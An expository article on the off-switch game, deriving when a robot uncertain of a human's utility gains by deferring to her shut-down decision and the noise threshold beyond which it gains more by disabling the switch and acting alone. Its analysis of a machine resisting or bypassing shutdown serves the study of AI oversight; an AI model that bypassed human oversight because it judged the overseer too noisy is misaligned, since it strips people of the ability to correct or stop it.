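# When a Robot Should Defer to a Noisy Human: Thresholds in the Off-Switch Game

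## The off-switch game and why a robot defers to a rational human

The off-switch game is a small game-theoretic model that AI safety researchers use to study when a machine has reason to let a person shut it down. One robot and one human play it once. The robot has a plan but is unsure how good the plan is for the human. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or show her the plan and wait, which lets her decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The conference version appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2017.

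The worry behind the model goes back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing imagined in a radio lecture that people might keep machines in their place by turning off the power at the right moments. But a machine with a fixed goal usually cannot reach that goal once it is off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors instead model a robot that tries to do what is best for the human but is uncertain about exactly what that is.

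### Rules and payoffs

Let U be the value of the robot's plan to the human, where switching the robot off has value 0, so the plan leaves her better off than an inactive robot only if U is positive. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without giving the human a say, for example by disabling the switch. It can defer, proposing the plan and waiting for her response. Or it can shut itself down. The human's choice matters only if the robot defers, in which case she either allows the plan or vetoes it by switching the robot off.

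| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the plan | Payoff if the human would veto it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Self-shutdown | 0 | 0 |

Each cell holds one number because both players receive the same payoff. Their interests therefore can't conflict, but the human knows U and the robot doesn't. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, model this as a game of incomplete information. Nature draws a value of U, the human sees it, and the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The human also can't simply tell the robot the value. If she could write down her preferences correctly, the robot would have nothing to ask.

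In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether the human can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell explained this design in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk. The game was meant to measure a machine's incentive to accept oversight, and that incentive exists only if the machine can also avoid oversight. Wängberg and colleagues stress that the same model applies beyond off switches, to any case in which an agent may hand a decision to a human.

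Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* gives a numerical example, which Neth (2025) retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with a human called Alice and an assistant called Rob. Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average, which is better than doing nothing. Rob has to decide whether to book immediately or ask Alice first.

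### The incentive to defer

The robot's belief is its probability distribution over U. For most purposes, the mean μ and standard deviation σ are enough to describe it. The mean is the robot's best estimate of the plan's value, and the standard deviation measures how far off that estimate is likely to be. Suppose the belief is a normal distribution with μ = 1. If σ = 0.1, the robot is almost certain that the plan is good, but if σ = 5, it assigns a 42% chance to the plan doing harm.

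The robot represents the human by her policy, π(U), the probability that she allows a plan worth U. If π(3) = 0.9, she lets a plan worth 3 go ahead nine times in ten. The robot knows π and takes it as given, which is why Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, remark that the robot is the only real decision-maker in this "game".

With a belief and a policy in hand, the robot can compare its options. The incentive to defer is

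Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's belief. The first term is the value of deferring. For each possible U, the plan goes ahead with probability π(U) and yields U; otherwise the human vetoes it and the payoff is 0. The second term is the best the robot can do without her. Acting is worth E[U], which is just μ, self-shutdown is worth 0, and the robot would pick the larger. When Δ is positive the robot does best to defer, and when Δ is negative it does better to leave the human out of it.

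### Theorem 1: a rational human

A rational human, in this model, allows the plan whenever U is at least 0 and vetoes it otherwise. So π(U) is 1 on one side of zero and 0 on the other. For this human, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved two things, which they call Theorem 1:

1. Δ is never negative, whatever the robot believes.
2. Δ is strictly positive if the robot gives some probability to U > 0 and some to U < 0.

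Deferring to a rational human yields U when U is positive and 0 when U is negative, so it always yields the larger of the two. Acting always yields U, and self-shutdown always yields 0. Neither can yield more than deferring for any value of U, so neither can yield more on average.

Deferring beats acting if U might be negative, because the human would stop a plan that the robot would have carried out. It also beats self-shutdown if U might be positive, because she would allow a plan that the robot would have dropped. Δ compares deferring with the better of these two alternatives, so it is positive only if both signs of U are possible. If the robot is certain that the plan is good, for example, it gets the same from deferring as from acting, and Δ is 0.

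When the human is rational, Δ depends on what the robot would do if it didn't defer. If μ is positive, the robot would act, and Δ is the average harm that her veto prevents, which is the chance that U is negative times the average loss when it is. If μ is negative, the robot would shut down, and Δ is the average benefit gained from her permission.

Rob should therefore ask. There is a 60% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and when she does, the booking is worth 30 to her on average, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. That is 8 more than booking outright, because deferring avoids a 40% chance of a loss that averages 20 (0.4 × 20 = 8).

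Rob still defers when confident about what Alice wants, but gains much less by doing so. In Neth's second version of the story, Rob's belief runs from −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the room. Booking is now worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob gains half a unit by asking.

The theorem still holds under some changes to the game. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends a signal about her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from it, and a robot facing a fully rational human still never disables its switch. The theorem depends more on the human's superior knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) traces the original result to the fact that the human has observed everything relevant that the robot has.

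### Deferring as a way of buying information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to a classic one about the value of information. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a decision-maker who maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. The evidence helps on average if it changes the choice and does no harm otherwise. Frank Ramsey had reached the same result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931 (Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*).

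In the off-switch game, the robot learns about U from the human's choice. A rational human vetoes the plan if U is negative and permits it otherwise, so the choice reveals only the sign of U. That is all the robot needs, because it is choosing between just two outcomes, the plan or nothing. Deferring to a rational human is therefore worth exactly as much as learning U perfectly and then choosing.

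This is also why the robot's uncertainty matters. In many standard decision problems, a robot that is unsure of its reward can replace the distribution with its mean and behave exactly as before, assuming it can learn nothing more about the reward. That assumption fails here because a human who knows U controls the off switch, and the robot can learn about U from the human's choice.

Neth points out that the analogy with Good's theorem is imperfect. In Good's theorem, someone who gathers evidence keeps all the original options and can ignore the evidence. A robot that defers gives up the decision, so it cannot carry on after a veto. This difference is harmless if the human is rational, because the robot would never want to overrule her. If she sometimes errs, the robot might want to, and then hearing her choice while remaining free to overrule it can be worth more than deferring.

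Theorem 1 also assumes less about the robot than Good's theorem does. Good's theorem requires an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and Neth doubts that real AI systems will meet either condition. Some agents that give extra weight to worst cases, for example, will turn down free information. Theorem 1 can do without much of this because it relies entirely on the human being right. Deferring to a rational human does at least as well as the alternatives for every value of U, so even a very cautious robot loses nothing by it.

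### The formula for a normal belief

If the robot's belief is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to defer to a rational human has an exact formula:

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Here φ(x) = exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The vertical bars mean absolute value.

When μ is positive, the gain from deferring is the value of deferring minus μ, the value of acting. The value of deferring is the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, which for a normal belief is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ). Subtracting μ leaves σφ(μ/σ) − μ(1 − Φ(μ/σ)), which equals σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ). When μ is negative, the alternative is self-shutdown, worth 0, and the gain is the same expression with |μ| in place of μ. For a given σ, the robot's incentive to defer therefore depends only on how far μ is from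 0, not on its sign.

When μ = 1 and σ = 1, the robot expects the plan to help but gives it about a 16% chance of doing harm. From standard tables, φ(1) = 0.242 and Φ(−1) = 0.159, so Δ = 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083. Acting is worth 1, and deferring is worth 1.083.

The incentive is largest when the robot has no preference between acting and switching itself off. With σ still at 1, Δ is 0.399 at μ = 0 and falls to 0.0085 at μ = 2. By μ = 3 it is still positive but below 0.0004. Greater uncertainty increases the incentive. At μ = 1, doubling σ to 2 raises Δ from 0.083 to 0.396.

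Decision analysts had this formula decades before anyone applied it to robots. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, credits it to Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work on choices between a safe option and a risky one. In Bickel's example, an oil company is deciding whether to drill a well. The company's belief about the well's value is normal, with μ = $10 million and σ = $20 million, and not drilling earns nothing. Perfect knowledge of the well's value would be worth $3.96 million to a company that cares only about average returns. This amount corresponds to Δ in the off-switch game, where the robot's plan takes the place of the well and a rational human takes the place of perfect knowledge.

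### A veto that ignores U

An off switch could also respond to something other than the plan's value. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, lightning may shut the robot down if it waits, and a strike is equally likely whether the plan is good or bad.

Let p be the probability that the plan survives the wait, so that deferring is worth pμ. If μ is positive, acting is worth μ, which is more than pμ unless p = 1. If μ is negative, self-shutdown is worth 0, which is more than pμ unless p = 0. Waiting for lightning can therefore at most tie with the best alternative. The robot's uncertainty makes no difference, since σ does not appear in any of these values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a 2015 result by Nate Soares and colleagues, who tried to adjust a robot's utility function so that it would accept shutdown, but could at best make it indifferent.

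The worked example shows how much the source of the veto matters. With μ = σ = 1, a rational human vetoes 15.9% of the time, and deferring is worth 1.083, so Δ is 0.083. If lightning switched the robot off equally often, deferring would be worth 0.841, and Δ would be −0.159. The difference of 0.242 exists only because the human vetoes the bad plans, and it equals the first term of the formula, σφ(μ/σ). The second term, |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ), is the expected value lost if the same number of vetoes fell at random.

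Real people misread proposals, press the wrong button, or approve things they later regret, though they tend to veto bad plans more often than good ones. In Neth's second hotel story, where Rob is 90% sure, asking gains only half a unit. If Alice gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability, whatever the stakes, Rob does better to book without asking once that probability passes about 1.2%. This threshold holds for one particular belief and one crude kind of mistake. How noisy can a human's choices be, in general, before a robot that wants only what is good for her should stop deferring to her?

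## How a Boltzmann-rational human makes mistakes

Whether a robot should defer to a human depends on what kind of mistakes she makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start with the extreme case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, since a toddler can hardly judge whether the car is driving well. Most adults fall between this toddler and the rational human of Theorem 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cover that range with a single number by assuming that the human chooses with Boltzmann noise, which means she can always make the wrong choice but rarely does when much is at stake.

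### The formula and its error rates

A Boltzmann-rational human allows a plan worth U with probability

π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β, her choice noise, is a positive number. Suppose that Alice, from the hotel story, has β = 10. She accepts a room worth 30 to her 95% of the time, but a room worth 5 only 62% of the time. A room worth −40, the worst that Rob thinks possible, gets past her about 2% of the time.

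As β approaches 0, the human becomes perfectly rational and never errs. As β grows without limit, her probability of allowing a plan approaches 1/2 whatever the plan's value, so deferring to her becomes no better than flipping a fair coin.

Her error rate depends only on how large U is compared with β:

| Size of U, in units of β | Chance of the wrong choice | Average loss from error, in units of β |
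|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

In the first row, the human's choice is a coin flip, but she loses nothing because both answers are equally good at U = 0. Each increase of β in the size of U multiplies the odds of the right answer by e, or about 2.7. The last column shows her average loss, which is the error rate times the size of U. It peaks at about 0.28β, for plans that would help or harm her by about 1.28β, and then falls. Disastrous mistakes remain possible, but they are so rare that they add little to the average loss.

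### Deriving the formula from noisy perception

Suppose that when the human chooses between allowing the plan and switching the robot off, she perceives the plan's value as U + ε, where ε is a random error. She allows the plan if U + ε is above 0. Let ε follow a logistic distribution with center 0 and scale β, so ε falls below any number x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x/β)). This distribution is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has somewhat heavier tails, and its standard deviation is about 1.81β.

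She allows the plan when ε is greater than −U. The curve is symmetric around 0, so this is as likely as ε being less than U. That probability is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), which is the Boltzmann formula. For Alice, β = 10 means that her impression of a room is typically off by about 18. She refuses a room worth 30 only if she undervalues it by more than 30, which happens 4.7% of the time.

The noise can also be modeled as a separate error for each option. If the plan and the shutdown each get an independent error from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail) with scale β, the difference between the errors is logistic, so the result is the same. This version also works for more than two options. She picks each one with probability proportional to exp(value/β), a rule machine-learning researchers call softmax. In the off-switch game the options are worth U and 0, so she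 allows the plan with probability exp(U/β)/(exp(U/β) + 1), which is equivalent to the earlier formula.

The logistic error is partly a choice of convenience. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* uses normal noise instead. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to measure decision quality, uses softmax because it makes the log-odds linear in utility, with a single number for the slope.

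### What β measures

β has the same units as U. If Alice values rooms in dollars and her β is $10, then in cents every U is a hundred times larger and her β is 1,000. Her choices are the same either way, since they depend only on U/β.

A person's choices can't reveal β by themselves. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choices show only how large the noise is relative to the scale of the rewards. Someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly can look exactly like someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. A claim about the right noise level is therefore meaningless until we fix the scale of utility. In the off-switch game, β is on the same scale as the robot's belief. Multiplying U, μ, σ and β by the same positive factor also multiplies Δ by that factor, so it doesn't change whether the robot should defer.

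A person's β also varies from one decision to another. The same person may study a mortgage for weeks but order lunch almost at random, and she chooses worse in a hurry. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) fitted a model of this family to choices people made under time limits, and a single parameter for their mental resources captured the gradual shifts in their choices well. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) replaces the constant β with a function of the situation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model on people's judgments of its outputs and usually assume one fixed noise level for all judgments. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the noise level vary with how reliable each judgment is likely to be. The off-switch game contains only one human decision, so a single β is enough, provided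 it is the β for that decision.

The meaning of β varies between papers. In the off-switch papers, including those by Wängberg and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues, a larger β means more noise. Much of the machine learning literature uses β for the inverse. *Human irrationality* (2021), for instance, calls β the rationality constant, where 0 means random choice and infinity means perfect choice, and Pitis uses it the same way. The two quantities are reciprocals, so a rationality constant of 0.1 is a choice noise of 10.

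### From Luce's axiom to inverse reinforcement learning

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce was the first to derive the rule from an axiom, in his 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. Under his axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available. Adding juice to a menu of tea and coffee may make both drinks less likely to be chosen, but the odds of choosing tea over coffee must stay the same.

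To derive the exponential, Pitis assumes that the odds of choosing a over b depend only on the difference d in their values, so they can be written as ψ(d). The odds of a over b, times the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(d/β) for some positive β.

The argument from Luce's axiom to the Boltzmann formula needs at least three options. With only two, as Pitis notes, any rising curve satisfies the axiom. The human in the off-switch game can only allow or veto, so the axiom is no reason to prefer the Boltzmann formula to another S-shaped curve. The best-known objection to the axiom doesn't apply either, because it concerns menus with near-duplicate options added, which have more than two options. For example, if a menu has ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different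 answer, all equally good, the softmax rule gives the paraphrases 91% of the choices.

Economists derived the formula from random utility. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, developed it into a statistical method for choices among separate options, such as a car or a bus. In that tradition, the random term usually stands for influences on a person's choice that the researcher cannot observe, so a commuter who takes the bus when the model rates the car higher may have a good reason.

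The off-switch game treats the random term ε as a mistake, because the human's payoff is U rather than her momentary impression, U + ε. If ε were part of what she wanted, U + ε would be the plan's true value, and she would know it and choose correctly. Theorem 1 would then apply, and the robot would never have a reason to bypass her. A robot that sees a surprising veto has to judge whether she made a mistake or knew something it didn't, and the formula fits both explanations equally well.

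*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) brought noisy choice into game theory. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses better strategies more often, but not always the best one, and expects the others to do the same. With logistic errors, as the noise goes to zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which every player responds perfectly to the others. The off-switch game needs only a small part of this theory because only the human makes errors. She doesn't have to anticipate errors by the robot, since she moves last and her payoff doesn't depend on anything the robot does afterwards.

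AI researchers adopted the rule for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do. *Limited or Biased* (2022), a study of simulated investors, traces this use to work by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum in 2005 and by Brian Ziebart and colleagues in 2010. A machine that assumed perfect choices would have to reject the correct account of someone's goals after a single mistake. Under the Boltzmann rule, a mistake only makes that account less probable, and a worse mistake lowers its probability more.

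*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for the Boltzmann rule, based on a person who settles for an acceptable average reward. Many patterns of choice would reach that average, and the Boltzmann rule is the most random of them, meaning the one with the greatest entropy. Using it therefore assumes nothing about her choices beyond how well she does on average. RLHF uses the same curve when a person compares two outputs, with the difference between the outputs' rewards in place of U.

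### Noise as a cost of attention

The theory of rational inattention treats noise as something the human chooses because thinking takes effort, whereas the derivations so far treat it as outside her control. She starts with a rough idea of the plan's value and can study it further, giving up β units of utility for each unit of information she takes in. She stops when more certainty would add less utility than studying takes away, so she still makes mistakes sometimes, mostly on plans where a mistake loses little utility.

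Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out the resulting choice rule in 2015. Pitis gives it in a form with one extra ingredient, a weight for each option that reflects how often she would choose it before looking. If p is the weight on allowing the plan, the rule becomes

π(U) = p/(p + (1 − p)exp(−U/β)).

When p = 1/2 this is the Boltzmann formula. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a related result by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, in which a person spends energy investigating her options. That result also requires her to start out indifferent between them.

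Rational inattention supports the Boltzmann human only where approval and veto seem about equally likely in advance. A human who usually approves the robot's proposals makes different errors. With p = 0.9, she approves a plan that would leave her worse off by β 77% of the time, and blocks a plan that would leave her better off by β only 4% of the time. The Boltzmann formula gives 27% for both errors. If her experience with the robot is good enough and attention takes enough effort, she approves every plan without examining it.

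### How well the formula fits people

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) report the largest test so far in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They recruited 4,900 people online to play 2,416 different two-player games, each with two possible moves per player, and recorded 93,460 decisions. Players got no feedback between games. The researchers scored each theory from 0%, for random guessing, to 100%, for the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same data.

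Nash equilibrium, which assumes perfect choices, scored 24%. A model with one fixed noise level (a single β) for all games scored a surprisingly high 82%. It used the logistic curve, but it also assumed that players dislike risk and think only one step ahead about their opponent, so noise doesn't explain all of the improvement. When Zhu and colleagues let the noise level differ from game to game, and let players' beliefs about their opponent's noise differ too, the score rose to 96%. Choices were noisiest in the more complex games, where people also took longer to decide, so much of what a single β misses is systematic. In a follow-up with 500 new games, players reported less confidence in their choices when a game was more complex.

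These scores deserve more trust than many good fits do, because Zhu and colleagues fixed the curve in advance and tested each model on data not used to fit it. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that quantal response equilibrium can match any behavior in any game unless the modeler restricts the form of the noise. Without that restriction, a good fit is no evidence for the theory.

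Their results describe the average player in each game. *A theoretical framework to explain non-Nash equilibrium strategic behavior in experimental games* (2025) instead estimated each player's noise level, or "temperature", from the offers they made when dividing points with a partner. On a scale from 0 to 10, 42.5% of players fell between 4 and 5 when the partner had to accept the offer (the Dictator game), and 62.5% did when the partner could refuse it (the Ultimatum game). Few were near either end. Such estimates depend heavily on what the modeler assumes people want. If a player gives away half the points out of kindness, but the assumed utility doesn't include kindness, the model counts the gift as noise.

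Choices between gambles provide evidence that people depart systematically from models of utility plus random noise. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) measured how compactly a few simple mechanisms could describe each person's choices, then compared these with choices simulated from such models fitted to that person. If people were only noisy maximizers, the real choices should have been about as regular as the simulated ones. For 65.3% of subjects, they were more regular than expected value plus noise would produce, at the 1% significance level. The figure fell to 57.0% for expected utility and 52.9% for cumulative prospect theory, which allows for loss aversion and distorted probabilities. The excess regularity was modest, and the test assumes that a person's choices are independent of one another, but about half of the subjects seem to follow habits or shortcuts that appear as noise in these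 models.

Unlike random error, habit can make someone repeat the same mistake every time. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) gives the example of a person who keeps taking the worse of two routes. The usual Boltzmann model still predicts with high confidence that she will take the better one on the fifth day. A robot using this model would treat errors in the human's veto decisions as independent, even though the human may be consistently biased.

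Data pooled from many people can make the Boltzmann rule seem to fit an individual worse than it does, which matters for a robot that faces one particular human. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 31 people chose between pairs of snacks. The Boltzmann rule, like many other choice rules, requires each snack to have one fixed value, and these values alone must determine how often people choose one snack over another. The pooled choices violated this requirement, but differences in taste between people were enough to explain every violation, even if each person followed the rule perfectly.

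### What the game assumes about the human

The formula brings three assumptions into the off-switch game. The first is that the human knows U perfectly, so noise affects only how she acts on that knowledge. For Wängberg and colleagues this is true by definition, since U is her own utility. But she can only know U if a stable U exists, and economists have long suspected that preferences shift with how one asks about them. For example, people often choose a safe bet over a risky one and then put a higher price on the risky one.

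O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, asked whether stable preferences plus noise could produce such reversals. Of 747 earlier experiments, 80–90% were consistent with a stable but noisy population. But a stronger test, which linked each person's choices to their stated valuations and assumed that tastes and noise were normally distributed, rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. Choices were the more cautious measure in about half of the groups and valuations in the other half, so no simple correction would reconcile the two. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that the normality assumption may be partly responsible for the rejections. If it isn't, the value that a robot should assign to its plan may depend on whether it asks the human for a yes-or-no answer or for a price.

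The second assumption is that her mistakes are symmetric. Under the Boltzmann formula π(U) + π(−U) = 1, so she is as likely to block a plan worth 5 as to let through a plan worth −5. People who approve by habit break this symmetry by letting through too many bad plans, while nervous supervisors who stop anything unfamiliar block too many good ones.

The third is that she errs mostly when little is at stake. This holds if β stays constant as U grows. If β grew in proportion to U, U/β would stay the same, and so would her error rate. Zhu and colleagues found that the scale and spread of payoffs helped predict how noisy people's choices were, so we can't assume β is constant. Wängberg and colleagues consider the softmax rule an unnatural assumption in many settings. One of their examples of human error is stock trading at millisecond speeds, where a person can't process the data in time. Such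 a trader is no more likely to catch a ruinous order than a trivial one.

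## Why noisier human choices weaken the robot's reason to defer

The noisier a Boltzmann-rational human is, the less reason the robot has to defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted this decline for robots whose beliefs are normally distributed with a negative, zero or positive mean. A short proof shows that the decline holds for every belief with a finite mean, and that Δ, the incentive to defer, changes sign at most once as the noise grows.

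### The proof

The human makes no choice if the robot acts or shuts itself down, so noise in her choices can change Δ only by changing the value of deferring, E[Uπ(U)].

If a plan is worth 10, a human with β = 5 allows it 88% of the time, so deferring yields 8.8 on average. At β = 10, she allows it only 73% of the time, and deferring yields 7.3. If the plan is worth −10, she allows it 12% of the time at β = 5 and 27% at β = 10, so the yield drops from −1.2 to −2.7. The extra noise lowers the average yield by 1.5 in both cases, because she blocks the good plan more often and allows the bad one more often.

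Calculus gives the same result for every U at once. The derivative of π(U) with respect to β is −(U/β²)π(1 − π), where π is short for π(U). Multiplying by U gives the derivative of Uπ(U):

−(U²/β²)π(1 − π).

The squares can't be negative, and π and 1 − π both lie between 0 and 1, so the derivative is negative for every U except 0, where it is 0. Its average over the robot's belief is also negative, unless the robot is certain that U is 0. So E[Uπ(U)] falls as β rises, and Δ falls with it.

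The derivative depends only on U/β and is never below −0.44, so one more unit of noise lowers Δ by at most 0.44 units, whatever the robot believes. Extra noise lowers Δ the most for plans that would help or harm the human by about 2.4β.

Because the proof takes one value of U at a time, β doesn't have to be the same for every plan. If the human's noise depends on the stakes, as it may well in practice, increasing β at every U still lowers Δ. The robot doesn't have to know β either. If it has a probability distribution over β that is unrelated to U, moving probability from lower values of β to higher ones lowers Δ.

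The robot's reason to defer depends on how much noise it attributes to the human, since π is the robot's model of her. Agrawal and colleagues accordingly say that the robot becomes more willing to act without the human if it thinks she is less rational. A robot that overestimates her noise has less reason to defer even if she never makes a mistake.

### From perfect choice to a coin flip

As β approaches 0, the human makes the right choice for every U other than 0, and Δ approaches its value for a rational human. Write that value as Δ(0). At any other noise level, deferring yields what it would with a rational human, minus the loss from her mistakes. She makes the wrong choice with probability 1/(1 + exp(|U|/β)), and each wrong choice loses |U|, so

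Δ(β) = Δ(0) − E[|U|/(1 + exp(|U|/β))].

In this version, Δ(0) is the benefit of a perfect veto, and the last term is the average loss from an imperfect one. The loss is at most about 0.28β for any single plan, so the average loss is also within that limit. Any robot therefore does better to defer if β is less than about 3.5 times Δ(0). This guarantee is crude, since the robot may have reason to defer at much higher noise levels, but it holds whatever the shape of the robot's belief.

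As β grows without limit, the human allows every plan with probability 1/2, and deferring is worth μ/2. If μ is positive, the robot could have had μ by acting, so it loses μ/2. If μ is negative, it could have had 0 by shutting itself down, and deferring again leaves it |μ|/2 worse off. In both cases

Δ approaches −|μ|/2.

The standard deviation σ has no effect on this limit, because the human has become equivalent to lightning that strikes half the time.

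Between these two limits, Δ is continuous and strictly decreasing as noise increases. If μ is not 0 and U could have either sign, Δ starts above zero, by Theorem 1, and ends below it, so it crosses zero exactly once. The noise level at the crossing is the deference threshold, β*. The robot does better to defer when the noise is below β* and to decide alone when it is above. For a normal belief, the threshold is σ²/(2|μ|), which the next section derives.

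Two kinds of belief have no such crossing:

- If μ = 0 and the robot is not certain that U is 0, Δ falls toward 0 but never reaches it. A robot with a normal belief centered on 0 therefore defers at every finite β. Acting and self-shutdown are both worth 0 to it, so it has no good guess for the human to spoil, and even a very noisy human is right slightly more often than wrong. The gain can be tiny. With σ = 1, it is 0.399 for a rational human but only about 0.025 at β = 10.
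- If U can have only one sign, Δ starts at 0, and the slightest noise makes it negative. A robot that is sure its plan will help, but not how much, has nothing to gain from a veto.

In the hotel story, whether Rob should ask a noisy Alice depends on what he believes the room is worth to her. In the first version, he thinks it is worth anywhere from −40 to 60, and asking a rational Alice gains 8. If Alice has β = 10, her mistakes reduce that gain by about 1.5 on average, to about 6.5. In the second version, Rob's belief runs from −10 to 90, and asking a rational Alice gains only 0.5. Mistakes at β = 10 now lose about 1.0, so Rob does better to book without asking. Alice is equally noisy in both versions, but in the second she has few bad bookings to prevent and many good ones she might block by mistake.

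### A worked example

For a normal belief with μ = 1 and σ = 1, acting is always worth 1, and Δ changes with the noise as follows:

| Choice noise β | Value of deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.083 | +0.083 |
| 0.25 | 1.059 | +0.059 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.728 | −0.272 |
| infinity | 0.500 | −0.500 |

A little noise lowers Δ only slightly. Raising β from 0 to 0.25 lowers Δ by 0.024, while raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers it by another 0.059. At low noise, the human errs mainly on plans whose value is within a few β of 0. As β grows, more plans fall within that range and the typical mistake loses more value, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of β. For small β, the loss is about 1.64β² times the belief's probability density at U = 0. In this example the density is 0.242, which gives a loss of about 0.025 at β = 0.25, close to the exact 0.024.

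At β = 0.5, deferring and acting are equally good. A human this noisy still makes the right choice 88% of the time when a plan is worth 1, the value the robot expects this plan to have. But the robot's own best guess, that the plan is good, is right 84% of the time, the probability that U is positive. Deferring is better only if the harm she prevents by blocking bad plans outweighs the value lost when she blocks good ones.

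Beyond the threshold, Δ falls slowly toward its limit of −0.5. At β = 2 it is only a little over halfway from 0 to that limit, because the human still tends to recognize when a plan is several units better or worse than nothing.

The Δ column is the same for a robot with μ = −1. Agrawal and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change if we reverse the sign of every possible value of U in the robot's belief. They assume only that the human's errors are symmetric, as they are under the Boltzmann formula. With μ = −1, the robot's best alternative is to shut itself down, which is worth 0 instead of 1. The value of deferring is also lower by 1 in every row, so the difference between the two is unchanged.

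### Splitting Δ into two terms

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take another route to the effect of human error. Their Theorem 2 splits Δ into a gain and a loss, assuming that the robot's belief is normal. Let C be the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. If μ is positive, the robot's best guess is to act, so C is a veto. If μ is negative, its best guess is to shut down, so C is permission to go ahead. Let π′(U) be the slope of the human's policy, the rate at which her probability of allowing a plan rises with the plan's value. Then

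Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|Pr(C).

The proof relies on Stein's identity, a standard fact about the normal distribution. If U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then for any well-behaved smooth function f,

E[Uf(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)].

The identity holds because the normal density p has slope p′(U) = −(U − μ)p(U)/σ². We can therefore replace (U − μ)p(U) with −σ²p′(U) in the integral for E[(U − μ)f(U)]. Integration by parts then moves the derivative from p to f, leaving σ²E[f′(U)].

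With the human's policy π in place of f, the value of deferring becomes

E[Uπ(U)] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[π′(U)].

The next step is to subtract the value of the robot's best alternative. If μ is positive, that alternative is acting, which is worth μ, and subtracting μ from μE[π(U)] leaves −μ(1 − E[π(U)]). Here 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability of a veto, which is Pr(C). If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so the term stays μE[π(U)], which equals −|μ|E[π(U)]. Here E[π(U)] is the probability that she allows the plan, which is again Pr(C). Both cases give the formula in the theorem.

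The two terms have the same meaning as they do for a rational human. |μ|Pr(C) is the expected loss if the human's overrides were random, and σ²E[π′(U)] is the gain from their not being random. This gain equals the covariance between U and π(U), which measures how much the human's permission varies with the plan's value. When the gain is written as a covariance, the split holds for any belief with finite variance. We need the normal distribution only to write the covariance as σ²E[π′(U)].

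For a rational human, the theorem reduces to the formula in the first section. Her policy is flat except for a jump from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so its average slope is the density of the robot's belief at 0, φ(μ/σ)/σ. Multiplying by σ² gives σφ(μ/σ). The second term becomes |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ), because she overrides the robot exactly when its best guess has the wrong sign.

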